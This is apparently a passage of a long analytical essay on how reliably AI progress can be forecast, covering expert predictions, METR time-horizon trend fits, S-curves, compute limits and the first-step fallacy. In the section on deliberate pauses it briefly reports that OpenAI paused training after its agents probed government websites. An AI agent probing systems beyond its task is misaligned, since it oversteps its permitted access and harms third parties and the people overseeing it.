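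Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most disputed of the three forecasts. At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions, so he wasn't predicting that they would be out of work by then.

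The first deadline was September 2025, when AI was writing about half of the new code even at Google, and less than that in Sonar's survey of the wider industry. In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with, but in March 2025 he had spoken of "the code", without limiting the claim to his own company. As a forecast about programming in general, it was wrong in September 2025 and again in March 2026, when the 12 months were up. AI's share of new code at Google in 2026 was 75%, well short of "essentially all".

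Even so, anyone who planned for Amodei's forecast would have been better prepared than someone who expected little change. He had the direction right. Google's share tripled in less than two years, and a company like Google may reach 90% only a year or two later than he predicted.

### Older predictions as a group

Famous mistakes are a poor sample of predictions because people remember them for being wrong. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to be more systematic in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), using a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

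Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no good evidence for it. Their collection consisted mostly of statements that people had chosen to publish, which is a weakness because someone who thinks human-level AI is 200 years away has little reason to write about it.

Surveys reduce this bias by also asking people who would never have volunteered a date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces several old ones. In about 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long machines would take to reach adult human level. Ten years was the answer of 1%, while 17% said 20 years, 19% said 50, and 25% said more than 50. Most of Simon's colleagues evidently didn't share his optimism. At a 2006 conference marking the field's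 50th anniversary, 41% of those who voted said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

These answers don't fit the joke that AI is always 20 years away. Some of the sceptics' specific forecasts have also turned out wrong. Even enthusiasts underestimated how soon AI would pass a school exam. When Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 of them at a conference on AGI in 2009, the middle estimate for AI to pass an exam for nine-year-olds was 2030, but GPT-4 was passing exams for adults in 2023.

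Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 that received 170 responses. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2022, and a 50% chance by 2040. No such AI existed in 2022, an outcome the median respondent had considered 90% likely. The 2040 date is also close to the 2042 date from the newest AI Impacts survey, which defines the milestone more strictly. The AI Impacts forecast moved from 2061 to 2042 over successive surveys, so the 2040 date has needed less revision.

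### Do forecasters overestimate changes in the world?

The record only partly supports the common summary that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how fast the world will change. They did underestimate results on MATH and the mathematical olympiad, and predictions about radiologists, AI-written code and Elon Musk's self-driving cars did prove too early. The pattern is plausible, since hospitals and companies change more slowly than models improve. But Steinhardt's forecasters overestimated progress on a benchmark of altered images, and participants in the persuasion tournament underestimated a change in the world, the growth of spending on AI. They expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost well under $100 million, although OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

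Simon doesn't really fit either. He predicted what machines would be able to do, not how quickly companies would adopt them, so slow adoption doesn't explain his error. He had seen programs prove theorems and play board games, and he wrongly expected the same approach to extend to all human work.

Selective memory accounts for part of the pattern. Anyone who said in 2016 that hospitals would still need radiologists in 2026 was right, but such forecasts are rarely quoted. Timothy B. Lee's bet against self-driving cars is a rare case in which a cautious forecast about the world was written down, given a deadline and remembered. The famous quotations omit many cautious forecasts. In Michie's poll, more than twice as many people said 50 years or longer as said 20 years or less.

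Vague wording also affects how accurate a forecast appears. A benchmark forecast has a number, a date and a scoring rule, so everyone can see that 12.7% was wrong. Amodei's 90% forecast had a number and a date but didn't say which programmers it covered, so critics could test it against the whole industry while he tested it against Anthropic. It was a clear overestimate for the industry but may have been nearly right for Anthropic. Hinton could likewise narrow his forecast about radiologists to one about reading images. If critics choose the broadest reading of each vague forecast, they will find more overestimates than the forecasters would accept.

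The choice of questions biases the record in the other direction. Contest organisers prefer benchmarks on which models still do badly, because a saturated one gives forecasters nothing to predict. When the best model scores 7%, as on MATH in 2021, the best score can rise by up to 93 points but cannot fall, so a large error is more likely to be an underestimate. A new benchmark also attracts researchers who want to beat it. Researchers put less of this effort into defending models against altered images, and progress there fell short of the forecast.

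The predictions about benchmarks and those about jobs and products also came mostly from different people. Practised forecasters answered most of the benchmark questions. They knew they would be scored, and such forecasters tend to stay close to past rates of change. Many of the predictions about jobs and products came from company heads and famous scientists, who spoke in public and were not scored. The contrast between the two sets of predictions may therefore come from how cautious or bold the people were, rather than from whether they were predicting test results or real-world effects. A fair comparison would need the same people to answer both kinds of question for the same date.

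The persuasion tournament comes closest so far to testing the common summary, that forecasters underestimate AI's capabilities and overestimate its effects on the world. The forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores also overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would be, and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by 2024. This fits the summary, but those technologies have little to do with AI. Respondents to Karger and colleagues' study have now forecast both AI's capabilities and US economic growth up to 2030. If AI turns out more capable than they expected while growth stays below 2.5%, that will be much better evidence for the summary than a list of famous quotations. Until then, the record gives good reason to treat experts' median forecasts of benchmark scores as probably too low, and to discount a confident date for the end of a profession unless the forecaster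 has a record that someone else has scored.

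## When can a trend in AI progress be extended into the future?

An extrapolation is easier for other people to check than a forecast based on expert judgment. The forecaster chooses a measure, a period and a type of curve, fits the curve to past results, states the error and extends the curve to a later date. Anyone with the same data can repeat these steps and see how different choices change the forecast.

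*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contains a typical example. The measure is METR's 80% time horizon, the period runs from February 2019 to November 2025, and the curve is an exponential. The researchers took the logarithm of each horizon h and fitted a straight line,

log h = a + b × d

where d is the number of days since the first model. Ordinary least squares finds the values of a and b that make the squared distances between the line and the points as small as possible in total. The doubling time is then log 2 divided by b. The researchers extended the line to the end of 2030.

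The trend line was fitted to only ten of METR's 32 models, those with "gpt" in their names. That leaves out every Claude model and includes gpt-oss-120b, a free model that never led the field. The line therefore shows the trend for one family of models, which may differ from the trend among the most capable models.

A close fit is weaker evidence for a trend than it looks. METR's original regression had an R² of 0.98, so the line accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But because horizons had grown from seconds to hours, an AI model's horizon could be double or half what the line predicted and hardly lower the R². When METR (2026) refitted the series with its January task suite, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but a straight line fit the points slightly less well.

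The error range given with a forecast usually covers only the scatter in the data. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted that agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, around December 2026. They resampled their data 10,000 times and got a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Even for that interval, they had to assume that they had chosen the right type of curve and that nothing about AI development would change.

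### The choice of period

METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Starting from 16, the two doubling times that people quote most often give very different forecasts:

| Doubling time | After 12 months | After 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 161 hours | 1,625 hours |
| 7 months | 52 hours | 172 hours |

At the faster rate, the forecast is four 40-hour weeks by the end of the first year and about 41 by the end of the second. At the slower rate, it is just over one week and then about four. Both rates come from METR's data, and they differ mainly in that the slower one includes the years before 2024.

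A trend fitted to a long period averages out the noise of individual models, but it may combine years in which companies improved models by different methods. A trend fitted to a short period is more relevant if the rate has changed, but it rests on few data points. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He had also seen reasonable arguments for a jump to eight-hour tasks by then, because companies were greatly expanding a newer kind of training. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, so extending the existing trend gave the better forecast that summer.

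The same choice affects claims of acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But METR also warned, according to Infobae, that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration would be a return to normal.

The scale can also make one period look faster than another. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4 in March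 2023 and o1 in December 2024, whose time horizon Lee puts at about 40 minutes. A fit that starts in 2023 or 2024 therefore includes some of these easier gains. Growth since o1 doesn't include them, and it has been at least as fast.

### Why an S-curve is hard to recognise early

Every exponential trend in a physical quantity ends eventually, and many of them turn out to be the first part of an S-curve. The standard S-curve is the logistic. If a quantity starts at 1 and has a ceiling K, the two curves are

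exponential: y = e^(rt)

logistic: y = K / (1 + (K − 1) × e^(−rt))

With a ceiling of 100, both start at 1 and grow at practically the same rate:

| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential | Logistic | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 7% |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 13% |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 24% |
| 6 | 64 | 39 | 39% |
| 7 | 128 | 56 | 56% |

The lower end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is 47% below the estimate, so a shortfall of 7% would be too small to detect. Even after six doublings, a single model on the logistic curve would be less than 47% below the exponential. The gap exceeds 47% only at the seventh doubling, when the logistic curve has already passed half its ceiling. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, seven doublings take about two years.

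Fitting a line through many models' results reduces the random part of this error, but it doesn't remove errors the models share, such as those that come from testing them all on the same tasks.

Forecasters can also learn almost nothing about the height of the ceiling from the early data. With a ceiling of 1,000 instead of 100, the logistic reaches 114 when the exponential reaches 128. A forecaster who correctly guesses that growth will level off still can't tell from the curve whether that will happen next year or after another thousandfold increase.

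### A levelling-off curve fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models in METR's original data. They put the curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had earlier considered a logistic curve and reported that its inflection point was far in the future.

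Much of the difference between METR's exponential and Ge and colleagues' logistic probably comes from how each fit measured error. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for a ten-second horizon as for a two-hour one. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself. On that scale, an error of a few seconds on GPT-2 hardly matters, and the last few models largely determine the curve. Their logistic had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR hadn't fitted its curve to minimise that error, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

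Newer models have since exceeded the ceiling implied by the logistic curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, and the leading models on either side of that date had METR horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes (o3) and 1 hour 50 minutes (Grok 4), according to the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The ceiling must therefore have been roughly three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, five days after the last model in the data, and reached 4 hours 50 minutes on the same task suite. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on the newer suite the following February.

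Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which treats the horizon as the product of two S-curves. One represents the base model and the other its training in step-by-step reasoning:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Their fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR's seven-month doubling trend, extended from GPT-5, gives a time horizon of about nine hours for September 2026. The figure reported for GPT-6 Astra that month is about 40 hours, or perhaps 26 after allowing for the change of task suite. That is well above both projections, although one uncertain number can't rule out a slowdown that starts later.

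They say that continued exponential growth remains plausible, but they wanted to show that forecasts of it are fragile. The failure of their curves does not refute that argument. In early 2026, two models with opposite forecasts fit the same data acceptably, and only new results could show which forecast was better.

### How successive S-curves sustain an exponential

The product of two S-curves also explains how growth can stay exponential even though each method behind it eventually stops producing gains. Suppose each new method multiplies the horizon by eight over a year and then stops helping. If each method starts when the last one ends, the horizon is 8 times as long after one year, 64 times after two and 512 times after three, which forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If no new method arrives in the fourth year, the line goes flat.

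In Ge and colleagues' reading of recent history, companies first improved models by adding data and making them larger, then turned to training in reasoning when those gains became too expensive, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. They also prove that the product of a fixed number of evenly spaced S-curves grows more and more slowly until the last one is used up, so steady exponential growth requires new methods to keep arriving at a steady rate.

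The decline of one method is, by itself, weak evidence that the overall trend will end. Someone who noticed in 2024 that larger models were bringing smaller gains was right about that limit but could still have been badly wrong about progress in 2025. Extrapolating the trend assumes that researchers will keep finding new methods about as often as they did during the period used to fit it. They have done so for more than a decade, but they may not continue to.

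### Backtests

A forecaster can test a method by holding back the latest results and trying to predict them. Pimpale and colleagues did this for six methods, using 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then used each method to predict every group after the first by fitting it to all the earlier groups.

Two of the methods predicted a benchmark score directly, from either the release date or the amount of training computation. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. One such measure was the model's Elo rating, which comes from people choosing the better of two answers. The other, called PC-1, is the single number that best summarises a model's results across benchmarks. The typical errors for leading models, in percentage points, were:

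| Intermediate step | From training computation | From release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on release date improved when they first predicted a general measure and then used it to predict the score of interest. This fits an earlier finding by David Owen, cited by Pimpale and colleagues, that training computation could predict the average benchmark score over many tasks but not scores on individual tasks. Surprises on single tasks partly cancel out in an average, which is a reason to trust an extrapolated index more than an extrapolated score on a single test.

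However, some of the test periods lasted only two months, which made the forecasts easier. An error of 9.5 points is therefore weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues made such forecasts using release dates and Elo ratings. They predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would score 87% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified (85% elsewhere in the paper), and models in a simple scaffold 54%. The scaffold matters a great deal on this benchmark, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in their simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks that developers had given less attention, the forecasts were much closer, at 66% for the best agents and 55% for models in a simple scaffold.

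*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of language models, lists Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 as the last SWE-bench milestone before the forecast date. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for it, so the forecast for the best agents was about six points too high, a respectable result for a prediction made 11 months ahead. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low because it left out the new reasoning methods. They had also assumed that a perfect model would score 100%, but OpenAI later found faulty tests that could lower even a flawless programmer's score by up to 16 points, which may explain the whole error.

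*AI 2027* did worse on the same benchmark. According to a comment in tdo's thread, the scenario predicted a best score of 85% by the end of August 2025, but the actual best was about 75%. Another commenter noted that the scenario's fastest curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last, put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. With GPT-5 at 25 minutes in August, the commenter couldn't see how any model would reach four hours that year, and none did. But in May 2026 METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on its revised tasks, so the curve was only several months early.

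METR's three doubling times from January 2026 allow a similar test. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers 283 days after the release of Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, so each doubling time implies a horizon for Astra:

| Period of the fit | Doubling time | Forecast for September 2026 | Using the interval for Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 15 hours | 8–33 hours |
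| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours | 13–54 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 48 hours | 26–110 hours |

The reported 40 hours is closest to the forecast from the shortest period. Cotra had calculated that the long-run trend, from 2019 to 2025, implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Astra exceeded that months earlier. If Astra's figure is roughly correct, the long-run rate was too slow. The result doesn't show which of the two faster rates was right, because 40 hours lies within both of their ranges.

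### Growth in computing power, money and data

Release dates predict models' scores, and Pimpale and colleagues use the date as a stand-in for better algorithms and more training computation. Extending a trend to future dates therefore assumes that algorithms will keep improving and training computation will keep growing as they did before.

In a simple model, a trend in AI progress can slow because training computation grows more slowly. If the time horizon is proportional to C^m, where C is training computation, and C doubles every a months, then the horizon doubles every a/m months. With computation doubling every six months and the horizon every 3.6, m is about 1.7. If computation then doubled only once a year, the horizon would double every 7.2 months. A one-year forecast based on the earlier trend would be too high by a factor of about three, even though progress had not hit a ceiling.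 Progress also depends on algorithms, whose effect this model includes in m.

The best-known estimate of how long the inputs to AI training can keep growing is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). Training computation was then growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI concluded that companies could probably sustain roughly that rate until 2030, when a training run could use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. Electricity was the tightest limit. Chip supply would have allowed about 50,000 times GPT-4's computation, and data about 80,000 times, though the data estimate was especially uncertain. A separate Epoch AI study that year projected that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Running out of text wouldn't necessarily stop progress, because models can also learn from images, model-generated text and tasks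 a program can check.

These estimates are two years old and concern what is physically possible, not what companies will pay for. Epoch AI's researchers also found that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would multiply it by 33. Investors might accept that if revenue grows as fast, but financing could become the limit well before electricity runs short.

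More recently, after investigating Anthropic, METR reported no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would greatly slow progress over the following 12 months, according to Infobae. METR added that it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of these limits had changed several times during the work. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

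Researchers also disagree about what caused the recent speed-up. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause at Anthropic and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If Imas and Garicano are right, the fast trend should fade when budgets stop growing so quickly, but it could continue if METR is right.

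### Ord's case for a slowdown

In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord said he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His argument concerns reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind reasoning models. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he used OpenAI's published charts to show that letting a model think for 100 times as long improved its results about as much as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

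Companies could scale up reinforcement learning despite its inefficiency only because they started with so little of it. Suppose a company uses 99 units of computation for ordinary training and one for reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 100 to 109, another tenfold increase raises it to 199, and a third raises it to 1,099. The first two increases together less than double the total, but the third makes it more than five times as large.

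*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on METR's January revision, draws the same conclusion about the time horizon. It describes the fast pace since 2024 as temporary and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of computation.

Epoch AI accepts part of this. In *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025), it predicted that the computation used for reasoning training would soon catch up with that used for the rest of training, and could then grow only as fast as total computation, about fourfold a year. Growth in this one input would slow but continue, and Epoch AI's estimates for 2030 leave room for several more years of it. Its capabilities index rose by a steady 14 points a year from late 2024 to September 2026.

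Ord's arithmetic is hard to fault, and his date hasn't arrived yet. His argument is weakest in assuming that the method stays as inefficient as it was in OpenAI's early charts. Researchers have had strong reasons to improve it, and a more efficient version would be one more S-curve in the series. His argument is still a good reason not to extend the rate since 2024 beyond a year or two, because it identifies a cause of that rate that can't last.

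### Deliberate pauses

Physical limits change slowly enough to forecast, but companies' decisions can change the inputs to AI progress suddenly. Anyone who extends a curve fitted to earlier data assumes that companies will train as hard as they can. In August 2026, however, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios. The Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites.

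If all training stopped for L months and then resumed at the old pace, the curve would move L months to the right, and every later value would be lower by a factor of 2^(L/d), where d is the doubling time. At 3.6 months per doubling, a two-week pause lowers the horizon by 8%, far too little for METR to detect. A six-month pause lowers it by 68%. The real effect is probably smaller, because researchers can improve their algorithms while the chips are idle and because another company can supply the leading model if only one pauses.

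Pauses also affect METR's chart, which plots public models by release date. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. If an existing model is never released, the gap it leaves on the chart looks like slower progress, and extrapolating from released models would underestimate what companies have internally.

Pauses in training don't average out as measurement noise does, because they can only delay progress. They also become more likely as models become more dangerous, so they would tend to come when progress is fastest. A better forecast includes its condition, for example "a horizon of 160 hours by next autumn if no leading company stops training for more than a month". Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts because they let a government compare the results of different policies.

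### Conditions for trusting an extrapolation

A long record of growth is better evidence that growth will continue than that it will continue at any particular rate. Moore's law is the standard example of a trend that kept going. The Indian Express recounts that Gordon Moore saw the density of components on a chip doubling roughly every year and predicted that this would continue, and that the growth lasted more than 50 years. The original rate did not last, however, and in 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years. Someone who had kept to the original rate would have predicted a 1,024-fold increase over the next decade instead of a 32-fold one.

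The forecast should also be short relative to the record it extends. METR's series goes back to 2019, but the fast rate has lasted less than three years. A one-year forecast at that rate is more than a third as long as the period observed, and a forecast to the end of 2030 is longer than the whole period.

A stable measure is harder to find in AI than in chip-making. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the newly enlarged task suite as nearly saturated, and METR changed the suite again in November. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, sooner than the end of most forecasts people want to base on them. Such problems affect estimates of the rate of progress less than estimates of its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in the human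 working times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size moves the date of a forecast by 1.2 doublings, which is four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would also distort the rate.

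Knowing the cause of a trend helps most in deciding when to abandon it. If the time horizon is growing because companies train with more computation, a fall in chip orders would be a warning before METR's chart flattened. If the cause is unknown, the first sign that the trend is ending is a missed forecast. A successful backtest adds some confidence if it covered a period as long as the new forecast. METR's faster rates have passed one such test, over nine months.

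These conditions favour a forecast for autumn 2027 over one for 2030. If training continues, Astra's 40 hours on tasks like METR's would grow by September 2027 to about 130 hours with a doubling time of 7 months, or about 400 hours with one of 3.6 months. By September 2030, the same rates give about 4,600 and 410,000 hours, or roughly 2 and 200 years of one person's work.

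## Do early successes show that the path leads to general capability?

Even if METR's time horizon keeps doubling until agents can complete programming jobs that would take a person years, those agents might still be unable to run a school or judge which research question is worth asking. Present methods may be unable to produce such abilities at any scale, and extrapolating the trend can't show whether they are, because it predicts only future values of the time horizon. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized AI research from the 1960s until his death in 2017, thought that researchers kept taking for granted that their early successes would lead to general capability.

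### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, argued that limited early success is not a valid basis for predicting that a project will eventually succeed. Anyone who calls an achievement a first step has already assumed that there is a last step and that the path leads to it. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey's steady gain in height would not show that climbing could get it there.

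Dreyfus took the idea from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician and one of the first researchers in machine translation. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), Bar-Hillel observed that going from not doing something at all to doing it badly is usually a much shorter distance than going from doing it badly to doing it well. The reasoning that he and Dreyfus criticised has three premises and a conclusion:

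1. A machine can now do part of something for which people need intelligence.
2. Newer machines do it better.
3. General intelligence lies further along the same path.
4. Therefore, continued improvement will lead to general intelligence.

The first two premises may be true and well measured, but they would be just as true if the path stopped short, so it is a fallacy to treat them as proof of the third. The conclusion could still be true. Dreyfus also made the separate and much stronger claim that there was no reason to think AI was possible at all. He doubted that there was any sea route for Newman's speedboat, which in the analogy is on the right ocean but has a long way to go.

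One of his examples from the 1960s was STUDENT, Daniel Bobrow's program for solving algebra problems written in English. Bobrow called it a first step towards communicating with computers in ordinary language. But STUDENT worked by looking for cue words, so improving its algebra would not have enabled it to understand English. For example, it always treated "times" as multiplication, and would have parsed "the number of times I went to the movies" as "the number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies".

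Early success can still be evidence. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the success if the path leads there ÷ chance of the success if it stops short)

An impressive result is strong evidence that present methods lead to general intelligence only if a system without general ability would probably have failed to produce it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that present methods lead there. If a success was 90% likely if they do and 60% likely if they don't, it should raise her estimate only to 27%. If it was only 10% likely if they don't, her estimate should rise to 69%.

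### Watson, AlphaGo and GPT-3

Mitchell applied the argument to modern AI in 2021. She said the mistake was to assume that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any advance on one task seems to bring the field closer to the goal. Like Dreyfus, she thought the obstacle had always been common sense. She also warned that neural networks can learn shortcuts, which are statistical patterns that sometimes give correct answers for the wrong reasons but fail in new situations.

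IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM described it as "a first step into cognitive systems", and an executive said it could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. But treating a patient takes much more than finding answers to questions, and Watson did not transform medicine. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Its developers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains". Gary Marcus replied that some games that are easy for people are much harder for AI, such as charades, which takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. AlphaGo could do none of this, but it was trained partly with reinforcement learning, which AI companies later used to build reasoning models. In that respect it was a step towards more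 general systems, although nobody could have inferred this from its victory.

Mitchell's third example, alongside the claims for Watson and Deep Blue, was the description of OpenAI's GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence." That description fits GPT-3 much better than Watson. GPT-3 became the basis of the first ChatGPT, and its successors can do far more kinds of work than it could, though that doesn't show that they will reach general intelligence.

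### Machine translation

Machine translation, Bar-Hillel's own field, offers a longer record. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English. John Hutchins writes that the system used only 250 words and six grammar rules, but the demonstration made the front pages and raised hopes of high-quality translation in the near future. Bar-Hillel estimated in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) that annual spending on such research grew from about $10,000 in 1952 to $3 million in 1958. He thought researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones.

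In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to his survey, Bar-Hillel (1960) used the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen here, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that a machine would need a universal encyclopedia to know such things, and he dismissed the idea of supplying one as "utterly chimerical". He added that even an encyclopedia wouldn't be enough, because people also infer facts they have never stored. For example, someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room knows at once that there are more than five.

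Masterman (1959), who had read an earlier version, objected that English speakers didn't understand the sentence. The objection concerns only one example, and many other sentences depend on the same kind of knowledge.

Bar-Hillel also explained why partial success looked so convincing. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settles 16 of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 3⁴, or 81, versions remain. The program seems to have done more than 99% of the work, but guessing the other four words would give the right sentence only once in 81 attempts. He thought the last 20% of the problem would take many times the effort of the first 80% and that the final few percent would stay out of reach, a more pessimistic view than Karpathy's march of nines.

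He was right about the programs of his day. Translation improved greatly only after researchers replaced hand-written rules, first with statistics from large collections of translated text and then with neural networks. Even then, the remaining errors were hard to eliminate. The organisers of a leading annual translation competition titled their 2024 report "The LLM era is here but MT is not solved yet" (cited in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, 2025).

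Bar-Hillel was largely wrong about the field. He claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen", and he warned his colleagues against overestimating statistics, though statistics later helped to end the impasse. Current models, trained on a large part of the written web, have something close to the encyclopedia that he thought absurd. Yet he also wrote that machines would never translate consistently well unless they could learn, and Bar-Hillel (1962) allowed that a radical change of approach might end the impasse. He correctly identified what was missing but wrongly thought that nobody could supply it.

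The failure of a method is therefore much weaker evidence about a field, because researchers can change methods. Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave Dreyfus a similar answer in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He argued that the philosophers Dreyfus cited would be relevant to whether robots are feasible only if computers had to conform to crude models of behaviour, which they don't. But changing methods can take a long time. A forecaster in 1954 who expected good machine translation would have been right that it was achievable, but wrong about the method and decades too early.

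In chess, the early approach did eventually succeed. Forbes recounts that in 1967 Bar-Hillel planned to use chess to illustrate the fallacy, since a computer that plays the first six or seven moves well may not play the rest well. Then he heard about a strong new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT and went to play it. The program made standard moves within a second or so until the tenth move, when he deliberately played one that no expert would recommend. It calculated for a minute and a half and made a terrible mistake. Even so, chess programs kept improving with better search and faster computers until Deep Blue beat the world champion 30 years later. In 1967, nobody could have told from the early results that continuing with the same approach would work for chess but not for translation.

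### Why language models may be different

Supporters of the present path can reject the comparison with Deep Blue and Watson, because a language model isn't narrow in the way those systems were. Nobody had to rebuild GPT-6 Astra to move it from mathematics to contracts. Mitchell objects to inferring general ability from success at one task, but these models succeed at thousands.

Ethan Mollick tried to test that breadth in November 2026. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to operate the keys and the knob, and wrote six playable games on the first try. Mollick judged the model "almost" AGI. He defined AGI as matching most human experts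 at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. That definition leaves out physical work and most whole jobs, and he still found areas where the model fell well behind people.

The second part of the reply is that models have passed tests their critics chose in advance. Passing such tests is stronger evidence than a demonstration, because the critics picked tasks they expected a system without the missing ingredient to fail. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI.

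### ARC-AGI

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed judging a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires new skills rather than how many it has. A chess program may play superbly after millions of games, but its skill reflects how much it practiced. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) so uses puzzles that should be new to whoever attempts them. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

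The first two versions of ARC-AGI used static puzzles. In January 2026, the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), concluded that the reasoning of frontier models was still "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that they reasoned well only about subjects their training had covered. In March the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game.

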